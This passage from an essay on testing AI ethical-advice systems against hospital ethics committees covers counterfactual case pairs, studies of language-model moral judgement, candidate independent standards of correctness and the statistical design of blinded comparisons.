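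The tester writes two altered versions. In one, the man is still a Jehovah's Witness but says he will accept blood. By the committee's reason, the verdict should change, since there is no longer a refusal. In the other, he refuses because his brother died after a transfusion, and his religion doesn't come into it. Now the verdict should stay the same. Three imaginary systems all agree with the committee on the original case:

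| Version | Verdict that follows from the committee's reason | System that follows a competent patient's choice | System that reacts to "Jehovah's Witness" | System that always advises against transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Do not transfuse | Do not transfuse | Do not transfuse | Do not transfuse |
| He accepts blood | Transfuse | Transfuse | Do not transfuse | Do not transfuse |
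| He refuses because of his brother | Do not transfuse | Do not transfuse | Transfuse | Do not transfuse |

Only the first system gives the right verdict in both altered versions. The third gets the brother version right only because it never changes its answer. A system that changed its answer after any edit would get only the other version right. A tester therefore needs both kinds of pair and should report the results for each kind separately. With 40 pairs of each kind, a system that never changed its answer would score 50 per cent overall, which might look like partial success.

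Some changes are harder to interpret. If the tester changes the case so that the man is delirious and no longer has capacity, his religion is still evidence of what he would want, and committees might disagree about whether to transfuse him. The committee's reason in the original case doesn't settle this version, so the tester has to ask the committee to decide it before using it to score the system. Ideally the members would judge every altered case without seeing the system's answers or having the original case in front of them.

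A good score here also doesn't mean that the model's explanation is faithful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on clinical reasoning, distinguishes whether the cited facts support a model's answer from whether the model can identify a realistic change that would justify a different one. A model may do well on one and badly on the other, so a tester should score them separately.

Language models have failed on pairs much like the transfusion example. In July 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* published a study by Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang that made small changes to familiar puzzles and medical ethics cases. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the team work, describes two examples in its announcement. One is an old riddle in which a boy and his father are in an accident, and the surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that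 the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers rewrote the riddle to state that the surgeon was the father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was the mother.

The other was the classic case of religious parents who refuse a life-saving transfusion for their child. In the new version, the parents had already consented, but many of the models still recommended overriding their refusal. A test using only the original case would have recorded sensible advice from those models. The announcement gives no error rates, so it shows that this happens but not how often. The models are also now at least a year old.

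Chandak and colleagues tested three somewhat newer leading models on dilemmas in which they had altered the sentences that carried the ethical content. Rewording those sentences without changing their meaning reversed fewer than 9 per cent of decisions on average. Some of those reversals were ordinary variation between runs, since asking the original question again reversed 3 per cent. Reversing the ethical content changed 23 per cent of decisions.

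Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to values more than to wording, which seems right. But 77 per cent of decisions stayed the same when the ethical content was reversed. In some of those cases, opposing considerations may still have justified the original decision, and in others the model may have failed to take the reversal into account. The figures don't distinguish between these cases because they measure only how often decisions changed, not how often they should have changed.

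An edit that looks harmless may add evidence. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes edits that preserve a dilemma from edits that add something to it. When people criticised themselves while describing their own conflicts, models treated this as an honest admission and blamed them more. Similarly, if a tester has a patient's daughter say "I know I haven't visited enough", a committee could reasonably trust her account of her father's wishes less, even if the tester meant to change only the tone.

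*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses emotionally charged but morally irrelevant details for pairs where the verdict should stay the same. It notes that people's moral judgements also shift with irrelevant things like background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls. A committee might therefore fail some of these pairs too, which is another reason to give it the same test.

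Even the format of a question can affect a model's moral judgements. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which tested older models, subtle changes to the answer labels altered conclusions about the models' moral preferences. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses 14 scenarios to check for a related fault. A model judges the statement that people should do something, then the statement that they should not. Its two answers should be consistent whichever way it judges the action, so a tester can run this check without knowing what any committee would decide.

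### A refusal that affects someone else

The caesarean case that Rahimzadeh and colleagues put to ChatGPT in 2023 could be the first case in another pair. The model, which Meier calls ChatGPT4, wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well. But it repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what her doctors would recommend.

Meier was more worried that ChatGPT equated a refusal that endangers only the woman with one that also endangers her baby. In his view, a competent woman's refusal must be respected if she alone bears the consequences, as with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. Non-maleficence may outweigh her autonomy only when the baby is also at risk, because the baby depends on others and can't decide for itself. He found the problem by reading ChatGPT's reasons, since its answer contained no verdict.

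Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the version in which both the woman and the baby were at risk, so Meier inferred the equivalence from a single answer. A tester could check it on a current model by adding a version in which the complication threatens only the woman. Meier would allow the two verdicts to differ. Someone who believes that a competent woman's refusal always stands would expect the same verdict in both, but would still expect the explanation in the original version to include a reason why the danger to the baby doesn't change the verdict.

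## Independent standards for a moral judgement

If a system advised protecting the baby by overriding the woman's refusal of a caesarean, Meier might accept the answer, while someone who thinks a competent patient's refusal always stands would call it wrong. To score the answer, a tester needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the committee decided. Radiologists can check their readings against later diagnoses. Ethics has several possible standards, but none is as good as a later diagnosis.

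### Settled rules

The simplest candidate for an independent standard is a rule that nearly everybody already accepts, such as a law, a professional code or the answer to a very clear case. These rules give definite answers, and a committee can break them. For example, some of the Norwegian committees showed gaps in their legal knowledge, and identifying those gaps as mistakes requires no moral theory.

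Clear cases provide a similar test. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues describe an adult who is temporarily unconscious and needs a difficult emergency operation, which will probably succeed and save his life. His long-term prospects clearly outweigh the short-term pain, so a system that advised against operating would fail the test. Coin and Dubljević would at first let AI systems decide only clear cases like this. They evaluate the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, and call a case unambiguous when all three are good or all three are bad.

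Checking a system's decisions against settled rules could catch its worst errors. But people seldom bring a committee cases that such rules can decide, so the rules would probably resolve only a few of the cases where a system and a committee differ.

A definite rule can also need interpretation. Germany's ethics commission on driverless cars strictly prohibited distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that this could mean giving everyone an equal chance of being saved. The commission instead took it to mean that a car must not change course and sacrifice someone who was not involved. A car programmed with one interpretation could hit a different person than a car programmed with the other.

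Obeying a rule doesn't guarantee a good decision either. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people in Britain believed that rationing ventilators by age would be unlawful discrimination. Savulescu (2025) reports in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that doctors instead used "frailty", which the law did not mention. He considers it a proxy for the patient's chance of survival, remaining years and quality of life. If he is right, a tester who checked only for the word "age" would have approved decisions that had much the same effect as rationing by age.

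Professional opinion changes too. Savulescu recalls an inquiry into allegations that two British hospitals had steered children with Down syndrome away from heart surgery. About half of children born with the syndrome have heart defects, many of which surgeons can correct. Into the 1990s, some doctors believed that the disability made these children's lives not worth living. A tester who treated those doctors' view as the correct answer would have marked down a system that recommended surgery.

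### What happened to the patient

A hospital can find out later whether a patient survived, how much pain she had, how long she spent in intensive care and what she thinks of the decision. The committee doesn't control these facts, so they can expose mistaken predictions behind its advice.

Predictions about disability are a good example, since people often underestimate how good life with a disability can be. Savulescu and colleagues cite survey evidence that disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. If a committee advised against treating someone because it expected life afterwards to be miserable, patients who had the treatment can show that the prediction was wrong.

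Outcomes can help settle only the parts of the dispute that are predictions. Savulescu describes a 2024 study of major American heart transplant centres for children, which found only 26 patients with Down syndrome listed for a transplant between 1992 and 2020. They did about as well as other children. This is evidence against the idea that a heart would be wasted on such a child, though the centres may have listed only the healthiest candidates.

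But suppose the next child has trisomy 18, a more severe condition that often causes death in childhood. Someone who wants each donated heart to provide as many years of life as possible would give this one to another child. Someone who thinks every child has an equal claim would give this child the same chance as the others. They could agree on every survival figure and still disagree about who should get the heart.

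Even choosing which outcome to count is a moral choice. Suppose a committee advises continuing a man's treatment, and he spends 90 painful days in intensive care, recovers and says he is glad they kept going. The advice was right if the standard is his own later view, but wrong if the standard is to avoid prolonged and painful treatment. Anyone who combined the two standards into one score would have to decide how many days of pain his later approval outweighs.

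Only patients who survive can later say whether they agree with a decision, though their view may seem the most respectful measure of it. Suppose a committee advises treating 100 patients, 40 of them survive, and 36 of the survivors are glad they were treated. Those 36 are 90 per cent of the survivors but only 36 per cent of everyone treated. If the committee had advised stopping treatment and all 100 had died, no patient could have said whether stopping was right. A tester who relied on patients' later views would therefore tend to favour systems that recommend treatment.

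Research participants can say whether they think a committee decided correctly, but they may be mistaken about what they agreed to. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg discuss cancer patients who join early trials of new treatments, often expecting far more benefit than the odds justify. Their willingness to take part is therefore weak evidence that the committee was right to approve the consent process. It would be more useful to know whether they would have agreed if they had understood the odds.

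### What people would decide if they knew more

Another standard is what people would decide if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial. Philosophers call someone who meets these conditions an ideal observer.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take part of their method from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. Marshall argued in the 1970s that Americans knew too little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Researchers could test this by surveying people before and after informing them, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming it.

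They propose something similar for kidney transplants:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Tidy up the answers, add any features that ethicists consider relevant, and have new participants check the list.
2. Give people pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as a younger patient and one with more dependants, and ask who should get the kidney. Let them flip a coin instead, which shows which differences they think are too small to matter.
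3. Train a program to predict each person's choices.
4. Vary how much information people get, to measure how far ignorance affects their choices.
5. Vary the number of features described, from three to nine for example, to find out when people become confused.
6. Correct for bias linked to features that people agree should not count, such as race.
7. Use these results to predict what people would choose without the ignorance, confusion and bias.

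In an invented example, 100 people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney transplant. One patient damaged his kidneys by drinking, and 70 people choose the other. Another 100 people also learn that the transplant is equally likely to succeed in either patient, and only 45 of them choose the other patient. If the first group had assumed that the drinker's transplant would fail, the second result is the better guide to people's values, and the system should predict a narrow majority for the drinker.

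This standard is attractive because it holds people to principles they already accept. Almost nobody defends a moral judgement by saying it rests on ignorance or prejudice. Committees fall short of the same principles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that members rarely have time to review all the relevant information and may slip into groupthink. So a committee could be wrong about a patient by its own members' standards, and the members might agree that it was wrong if they saw the full file.

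But nobody can ask an ideal observer for a verdict, so the last step in the procedure is an extrapolation. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their experimental suggestions rough and say they have not tested all of them. They also admit that it may be hard to tell confusion from sensitivity to context. For example, a participant might give great weight to a patient's five children in a short description but almost none in a longer one. She may have lost track of the children, or the longer description may have mentioned a conviction for child abuse. If the conviction changed her judgement, correcting for confusion would discard a good reason.

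A well-informed, calm and impartial person could still have bad values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that such ideal observers may be inaccurate, and they treat the observers' judgements as evidence of what is right rather than as what makes it right. That position is sensible, but it means a system could match those judgements perfectly and still be wrong.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

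Moral philosophers usually test a view by a method called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named and Norman Daniels developed. They start with judgements made by people who know the facts, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer. Then they look for principles that explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they change one or the other, and they continue until all the principles and judgements are consistent.

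The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, people look for principles that fit their starting judgements, making only minor corrections. In the wide version, they also consider competing principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and they may revise any of their starting judgements.

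An invented example shows how this could reveal a mistake. A committee advises transfusing Mrs Genericson on the principle that a refusal counts only if somebody has assessed the patient's capacity. The members also believe that doctors should not give blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carries a signed refusal card. But nobody assessed that patient's capacity when she signed the card, so the committee's principle would permit a transfusion that its members think is wrong.

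The members could give up their view about the card, or change the principle to say that doctors should presume capacity unless there is evidence against it. If they prefer the new principle, they have to decide whether Mrs Genericson's head injury is strong enough evidence, and their original advice may turn out to be wrong.

This method can deal with hard cases that no rule settles, but it is more demanding than an ordinary committee meeting. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* reports that the pace of research ethics meetings leaves reviewers little time to reflect, although they could reflect on their work when interviewed outside the meetings. A tester who gave members time to reflect might find that they no longer agreed with some of their own decisions.

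Savulescu and colleagues propose a collective version for making policy. Researchers first survey the public and screen out unreliable answers, such as those that change with the wording of the question. A group that may include ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public then checks whether the remaining preferences fit the main moral theories. A preference is better justified the more theories support it.

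Screening moral judgements is difficult. In surveys that Savulescu and colleagues cite, fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. Savulescu and colleagues give little weight to survey answers that conflict with behaviour. Yet a woman who has just received the diagnosis may be frightened, and Rawls's conditions exclude judgements made in fear, so it isn't obvious which figure reflects people's considered view.

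For the second stage, Savulescu gives the example of a rescue boat that can reach either one sailor or five. In a survey of 109 people, 107 chose to save the five and 2 chose to toss a coin. A strict egalitarian would toss the coin, because it gives each sailor a 50 per cent chance. Utilitarians would save the five because that does the most good. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they did not know which sailor they would be. Saving the larger group gives each person a five in six chance of rescue.

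The next table adds two preferences from a worldwide survey about driverless cars:

| Public preference | Strict equality | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger number | No | Yes | Yes |
| Save younger people first | No | Yes | Yes, if they would live longer |
| Save women before men | No | No, unless it would increase well-being | No |

The method therefore rejects a preference for saving women that people around the world share, so it does more than repeat public opinion. But the result depends on which theories the deliberators include. Adding two more theories that forbid trading one life against another would produce a three-to-two majority against saving the larger number. The theories also aren't independent of each other. Utilitarianism and this simple form of contractualism agree on saving younger people because both count the years of life that a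 rescue is likely to provide.

Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready way to resolve cases where some theories support a popular view and others conflict with it. In his later article, Savulescu adds that it isn't clear how to decide whether to change the theory or the intuition. Many of the disputes that reach a committee are probably of this kind, so the method may narrow the options without determining which one is right.

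### When the right people have to decide

The standards so far assume that a decision can be right or wrong whoever makes it. Someone could object that an ethics committee's decision is right because the proper people discussed it in the proper way. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result:

- In perfect procedural justice, there is a separate standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to produce it. If a cake should be divided equally, the person who cuts it can take the last piece.
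- In imperfect procedural justice, there is a separate standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but a properly conducted one can still convict an innocent person.
- In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the result is fair, whoever ends up with the money.

If an ethics committee is like a trial, its decisions can be wrong, and a system that never deliberates could still reach the right answer. If it is like a series of fair bets, a system's agreement with it shows much less. Rawls insists that a fair procedure makes its result fair only when people actually carry it out. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take the money, even if a program could predict exactly who would have won.

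On the pure view, a committee's decisions are right because of the discussion that produced them. A system that skipped the discussion would therefore not be making right decisions, even if it agreed with the committee in every case. Its outputs could still be useful as forecasts, but they could not replace the committee's approval.

Parts of this standard are easy to apply. A tester can check the records to see whether enough members attended, whether they included a layperson and whether anyone had a conflict of interest. The standard also explains why people may object to a machine's verdict even when they like the result.

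However, it's hard to believe that procedure is all that matters. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund points out that a coin toss is at least as fair as a democratic vote. Adding discussion doesn't remove the problem. A research ethics committee could debate a trial for an hour, list every option that at least one member still supports, and pick one at random. Every member would have had a chance to speak, and every option on the list would have had an equal chance of being picked, but few people would want to be in a trial approved that way.

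People probably prefer a vote after a discussion to a coin toss because they expect it to produce better decisions. "Better" here can't just mean "produced by the vote", so it implies a separate standard. A vote, unlike a coin toss, selects what most members think best, which a defender of pure procedure could cite in reply, but this matters mainly if the members tend to judge well. North Carolina's Eugenics Board held hearings and heard appeals, but its sterilisations would have been unacceptable even if it had run the hearings perfectly.

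Estlund argues that a democratic decision has authority partly because the procedure is fair and tends to do better than chance, even though it sometimes gets the answer wrong. He also denies that knowing better entitles people to rule, because reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgement to an expert. The same objection would apply to a system that was more accurate than a committee, so accuracy alone would not give it the right to decide.

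This applies more directly to research ethics committees, which can stop a study, than to clinical ones, which only advise. A surgeon can take good advice from a source with no authority, so in clinical cases the accuracy of the advice matters more than who gave it.

A fallible procedure may also have to meet conditions before people should accept its mistakes. *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, which concerns legal and political institutions, proposes three. The procedure must be highly reliable, the decision must not result from a predictable failure, and the failures must be spread fairly evenly across the population. A committee that regularly disbelieved patients with a psychiatric history, and a system that had learned to copy it, would both fail the last two conditions even if they were right most of the time.

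### If there is no moral fact to match

Some people deny that moral questions have correct answers. On their view, there is a fact about whether a kidney patient has a certain disease, but not about which patient ought to get a donated kidney. This may seem to imply that nobody can test a moral judgement.

People who reject moral facts can still recognise bad reasoning. Many of them agree, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note, that moral judgements should not rest on ignorance, inattention, confusion or bias. They can call it a mistake if a committee refuses a patient because it misread his age, and they can object if it treats two identical patients differently.

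Reflective equilibrium doesn't require moral facts. Rawls called it "a kind of psychology", and it can show people what follows from their own values. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* takes a similar position about an adviser built from language models. The system does not establish moral truth. It records where intuitions and principles conflict and how it reached its answer, so a person can inspect and challenge the reasons.

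The system and the committee can also be compared against a standard the hospital chooses, such as what its committee members would decide after a week with the full file. The difference between their scores still depends only on the cases where they disagree, but it now measures how much better one fits the members' considered values than the other. In a hypothetical set of 15 disagreements, the members' later judgements might support the system in 9, while the patients' own views support it in only 4. Someone who denies that there are moral facts can accept both results and ask which standard the hospital cares about, while someone who believes in moral facts will also want to know which standard is the better guide to those facts.

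A person can believe in moral facts and still think that some cases have more than one acceptable answer. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues mention a "grey zone" in ethics and, for children, a "zone of parental discretion" in which parents may choose. If the system recommends continuing a child's treatment, the committee recommends stopping, and both options are within the zone, neither recommendation is mistaken. A tester should record the case as undecided instead of requiring the judges to choose one answer.

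Denying that there are moral facts doesn't help someone who wants to use the committee as the standard. Without such facts, neither the committee's answers nor the system's could be morally right or wrong, and a high agreement rate would show only that the system had successfully predicted the committee's decisions.

### Does every standard assume what it should test?

Every standard in this section depends on moral judgements about which laws are just, which outcomes matter, which influences count as bias and which theories are worth considering. A critic could say that testing a committee this way only compares one set of moral opinions with another.

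Philosophers have made the same complaint about reflective equilibrium. Before defending the method, Szutta (2013), in *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II*, sets out the objection that if our moral judgements merely reflect our culture and biases, making them consistent doesn't make them any more believable. The problem also arises in logic. Another encyclopedia entry called *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who justified rules of logic by the inferences people accept, and those inferences by the rules. He admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular".

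Daniels offers part of an answer. He requires the background theories that support a principle to rest, at least partly, on different judgements from those that led to the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what this rules out. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle to that effect. She then defends it with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and that nobody makes free choices. If her only reason for denying free choice is her original conviction, the theories add no support.

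A tester can apply the same idea to a committee. The standard can contain moral judgements, and even mistakes, as long as its mistakes are not the same as the committee's.

In an invented example, a committee decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 20 wrong. The system differs from it in 15 cases and is right in 10 of those. The tester doesn't know which decisions are right, and asks a panel to judge the 15 disagreements. One panel would make random mistakes in 20 per cent of all cases. Another would be wrong in only 12 of the 100, but the committee was also wrong in all 12, and 6 of them are among the 15 disagreements.

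| Who judges the 15 disagreements | Accuracy on all 100 cases | System judged right | Committee judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the truth | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| Panel with its own random mistakes | 80% | 9 on average | 6 on average |
| Panel that shares the committee's mistakes | 88% | 4 | 11 |

The less accurate panel correctly favours the system, though by too small a margin, while the more accurate panel wrongly favours the committee. Random mistakes shrink the measured difference between the system and the committee, but on average they don't reverse it as long as the panel is right more than half the time. Shared mistakes can reverse it, and adding more cases of the same kind won't correct this.

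The reply to the circularity objection works well against errors particular to one committee, such as a habit of distrusting certain patients or a misunderstanding of the law, because a panel from another hospital, or people who see more of the facts, may well not share them. Different kinds of standard also fail in different ways, so the committee is more likely to be wrong if the law, the patients' later views and an informed public all support the system's answer over the committee's than if only one of them does.

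The reply is weaker when a whole society makes the same mistake. Savulescu and colleagues describe research in which people deciding whom to save in an emergency always preferred those without a disability, even when the disability was mild. Many doctors also regard disability as a serious disadvantage. If this is a prejudice, a tester could replace the committee with a panel of doctors, then with a survey of the public, and find the same prejudice each time. The three groups would look like separate sources, so their agreement would make the tester more confident in the mistake.

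A tester can look for likely reasons for shared mistakes, such as the same training, information or interest in the result, and include people who differ in those respects. This can't prove that a standard is independent, because proof would require knowing which judgements are mistaken. Some of the evidence against the common view of disability came from asking disabled people about their lives. In North Carolina, the law allowed sterilisation, officials requested it and a private league campaigned for it. A tester in 1950 could have consulted all three and found no fault with the board, so the obvious people to ask would have been those it had sterilised.

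## Running a test against an independent standard

Once a hospital has chosen a standard, it can use it to compare the system with the committee. Suppose the standard is the judgement of assessors from other hospitals, who get the full file and plenty of time. A fair test would go roughly like this:

1. Write down the standard, the version of the system, the number of cases and the method of analysis before anyone sees a result.
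2. Choose the cases by a fixed rule, such as every request for advice over three years, so that nobody can drop the awkward ones.
3. Collect the committee's decision and the system's decision separately, so that neither can influence the other.
4. Pull out every case where they differ, and add a random sample of the cases where they agree.
5. Put the possible answers to each case in the same format, and hide who gave which.
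6. Have the assessors judge each case independently, and let them record that both answers are acceptable.
7. Reveal the sources and count.

Cases where the committee and the system agreed are included to catch shared errors, which the disagreements can't reveal. They also help blind the assessors. If every case has the same two options, such as "transfuse" and "do not transfuse", with a short argument for each, the assessors can't tell which cases caused a disagreement. For each agreed case, someone has to write a decent argument for the option that neither the committee nor the system chose.

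At the end, the tester should ask the assessors to guess which answers came from the system. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

### Forty disagreements

In a hypothetical test of 400 old cases, the system agrees with the committee on 360, or 90 per cent. Assessors judge the other 40, favouring the system in 26 and the committee in 14. Only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy, so the system's accuracy is higher than the committee's by 12 cases out of 400, or 3 percentage points.

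That could be luck. If the system and the committee were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. A sign test gives the probability that 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(40,26) + C(40,27) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.08

C(40,26) is the number of ways to choose 26 cases out of 40. Researchers conventionally want p below 0.05, so this result is inconclusive. The 95 per cent interval for the net gain runs from about zero to 6 points. If one more case had gone the other way, the split would have been 27 to 13 instead of 26 to 14 and p would have been 0.04, so 0.05 is not a sharp line between success and failure.

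To get a clearer answer, the tester needs more disagreements. With the same proportions, 60 of them would split 39 to 21 and p would be about 0.03. That would take another 200 cases. But the tester can't count on getting the same proportions. Even if the system really is better in 65 per cent of disagreements, a test with only 40 has less than an even chance of getting p below 0.05. The next table shows how many disagreements would raise that chance to about 80 per cent:

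| Disagreements in which the system is really better | Net gain at 90% agreement | Disagreements needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 points | about 30 | 300 |
| 65% | 3 points | about 90 | 900 |
| 60% | 2 points | about 200 | 2,000 |
| 55% | 1 point | about 800 | 8,000 |

An English research ethics committee that reviews six studies a month would take more than twelve years to produce 900 cases, and a hospital committee that hears two cases a month would take nearly forty. Most testers will therefore have to pool cases from several committees or settle for detecting only a large difference.

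Counting votes instead of cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If three assessors judge each of the 40 disagreements and their votes split 78 to 42, a sign test on the 120 votes gives p of about 0.001. But there are still only 40 cases, and three people who read the same file don't provide three independent pieces of evidence about the system. It is also a mistake to keep adding cases until p drops below 0.05, because testing repeatedly makes a false success more likely.

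The agreed cases need a separate calculation. Suppose the assessors judge a random 60 of the 360 and think that the shared answer was wrong in 6. That implies about 36 shared errors in all, with an interval from roughly 17 to 73. The system would then be right in 324 + 26 = 350 cases (87.5 per cent) and the committee in 324 + 14 = 338 (84.5 per cent). The shared errors would be about three times as numerous as the 12 cases the system gained, so a hospital might improve its decisions more by finding out what causes those errors than by using the system.

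The tester should also publish a list of the disagreements, because the sign test counts them all equally. Few hospitals would consider the system an improvement if its 26 wins were minor points about consent forms and its 14 losses included advice to transfuse competent patients against their will.

### GPT-4 against a newspaper ethicist

Several blinded comparisons of ethical advice have used a newspaper column instead of a committee. In "The Ethicist", a New York Times column, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared his answers to 20 dilemmas with GPT-4's. All 20 appeared after the model's release, which should have kept Appiah's answers out of its training text. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, so that differences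 in style would matter less.

In a 2023 pilot study, some participants rated single answers from 1 to 7 for usefulness, and others chose the more useful of two. None of them knew who had written each answer. Participants rated GPT-4's answers only 0.11 points higher, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.48. Those choosing between two answers preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. Members of the public recruited online preferred it 59.6 per cent of the time, business students 51.3 per cent, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5 per cent.

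Meincke and colleagues conclude that the experts found GPT-4's advice as valuable as Appiah's. But only 11 experts made these choices, and the interval around their 55.5 per cent runs from about 34 to 75 per cent. The study could easily have missed a clear preference for either adviser.

The main experiment had 642 participants, all laypeople, who each saw five of the dilemmas:

| What participants saw | Participants | Choices in favour of AI |
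|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 219 | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 211 | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 212 | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent may partly reflect a change in the question, rather than people changing their minds once they had read the advice. The first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which answer was more useful. Meincke and colleagues list this wording among the departures from their preregistered plan, along with a programming error that left out the attention checks. Because the plan was public, readers can take these problems into account.

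The difference between the last two groups is easier to interpret because they answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the sources lowered GPT-4's result by about 7 percentage points. In the invented hospital test, a shift of that size would move about 3 of the 40 disagreements from the system to the committee, changing the split from 26–14 to 23–17. A test that let assessors see the sources could therefore hide much of a real difference.

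Meincke and colleagues also summarise three earlier studies in which lay people assessed texts without knowing their sources. Howe and colleagues found in 2023 that people could not tell ChatGPT's advice from that of professional columnists, including The Ethicist, and preferred ChatGPT's. Dillion and colleagues found that people rated GPT-4o's advice above The Ethicist's, but some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training text.

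The third study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), compared GPT-4 with philosophy undergraduates. People rated the model's moral reasoning higher, but they could tell which answers came from the model. Meincke and colleagues suggest they could tell because nobody had told GPT-4 to imitate a human writer. Leaving names off the answers is not enough to blind assessors.

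### What assessors respond to

These studies measured which advice people liked, and people can like advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. One sample reply made GPT-4's style more like Appiah's, but this similarity doesn't remove the effect of GPT-4's fluent writing on participants' judgments.

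In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who had read both answers chose AI less often than participants who had read only the dilemma. These tended to be less emotional questions, such as whether to move someone's unattended belongings on a beach. Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract, so at least some participants seem to have valued a definite answer. That is reasonable when someone wants help, but a definite answer can be wrong, and vaguer advice may be more honest in a hard medical case.

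Length is a similar problem. A committee's minutes might give three lines of reasons, while a language model can produce a page that mentions every consideration an assessor could think of. The tester can have an editor cut both to the same length, say 150 words, and remove headings and polite phrases. The editor also shouldn't know the sources or which answer the tester hopes will win.

The tester could also measure the effect of style directly by including some pairs in which both answers give the same recommendation for the same reasons, one in the committee's plain style and one in the system's. If assessors prefer the system's version in 65 per cent of these pairs, a 65 per cent preference for the system in real disagreements is no evidence that its decisions are better.

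Assessors who share the committee's outlook will tend to forgive its mistakes, and editing can't correct for that. Members of the public may instead like a model's advice because it repeats conventional opinions that the committee had good reason to reject. A tester can recruit two panels with different backgrounds and report their results separately. If ethicists favour the committee and former patients favour the system, an average would hide that disagreement, which is the most important result.

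### When the assessors are divided

The clinical value priorities study by Chandak and colleagues shows how much the choice of assessors can matter. It tested 12 models newer than GPT-4, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though those now have successors. A language model drafted the dilemmas from published cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

The 25 physicians on the panel disagreed a great deal. Their kappa, in a version for many raters, was 0.24, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option got more than 70 per cent of their votes. On cases that divide physicians this much, a small panel's verdict depends partly on who is on it. If physicians in general split 70 to 30 on a case and a tester picks three at random as assessors, the majority of the three will support the less popular option about 22 per cent of the time. With nine assessors, this falls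 to about 10 per cent.

The models showed much less variation. Chandak and colleagues asked each one every question ten times, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. They were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose an option, the models still recommended one in about 99 per cent of responses. Testers therefore can't identify the hard cases by looking for varied answers or failures to choose, and a model's consistency doesn't show a committee that a question is easy.

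Estimated priorities varied among the models about as much as among the physicians, and the study found no significant difference between the two groups. But a hospital would probably buy only one model. Chandak and colleagues point out that a patient can normally ask another doctor for a second opinion, while a single widely used model would give everyone the same kind of advice.

The study doesn't rank the models by the quality of their decisions, because its authors designed the dilemmas to have no single correct answer. The physicians were a convenience sample, recruited mostly through American academic medical centres, and each volunteered about an hour. OpenAI funded part of the work, although its GPT-5.2 was among the four models that differed most from the physicians.

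Those four models gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did. A hospital that planned to use one of them could therefore add extra cases in which patients refuse treatment to its test, and have both patients and doctors assess them. It should report the results for these cases separately.

### Scoring the written advice

A tester can have assessors score each written consultation against fixed criteria instead of asking which answer they prefer. Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues developed a method for doing this in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*. Assessors consider the ethics question, the information specific to the consultation, the ethical analysis, and the conclusions or recommendations. They then give the whole record a score from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong), where 3 and 4 count as acceptable.

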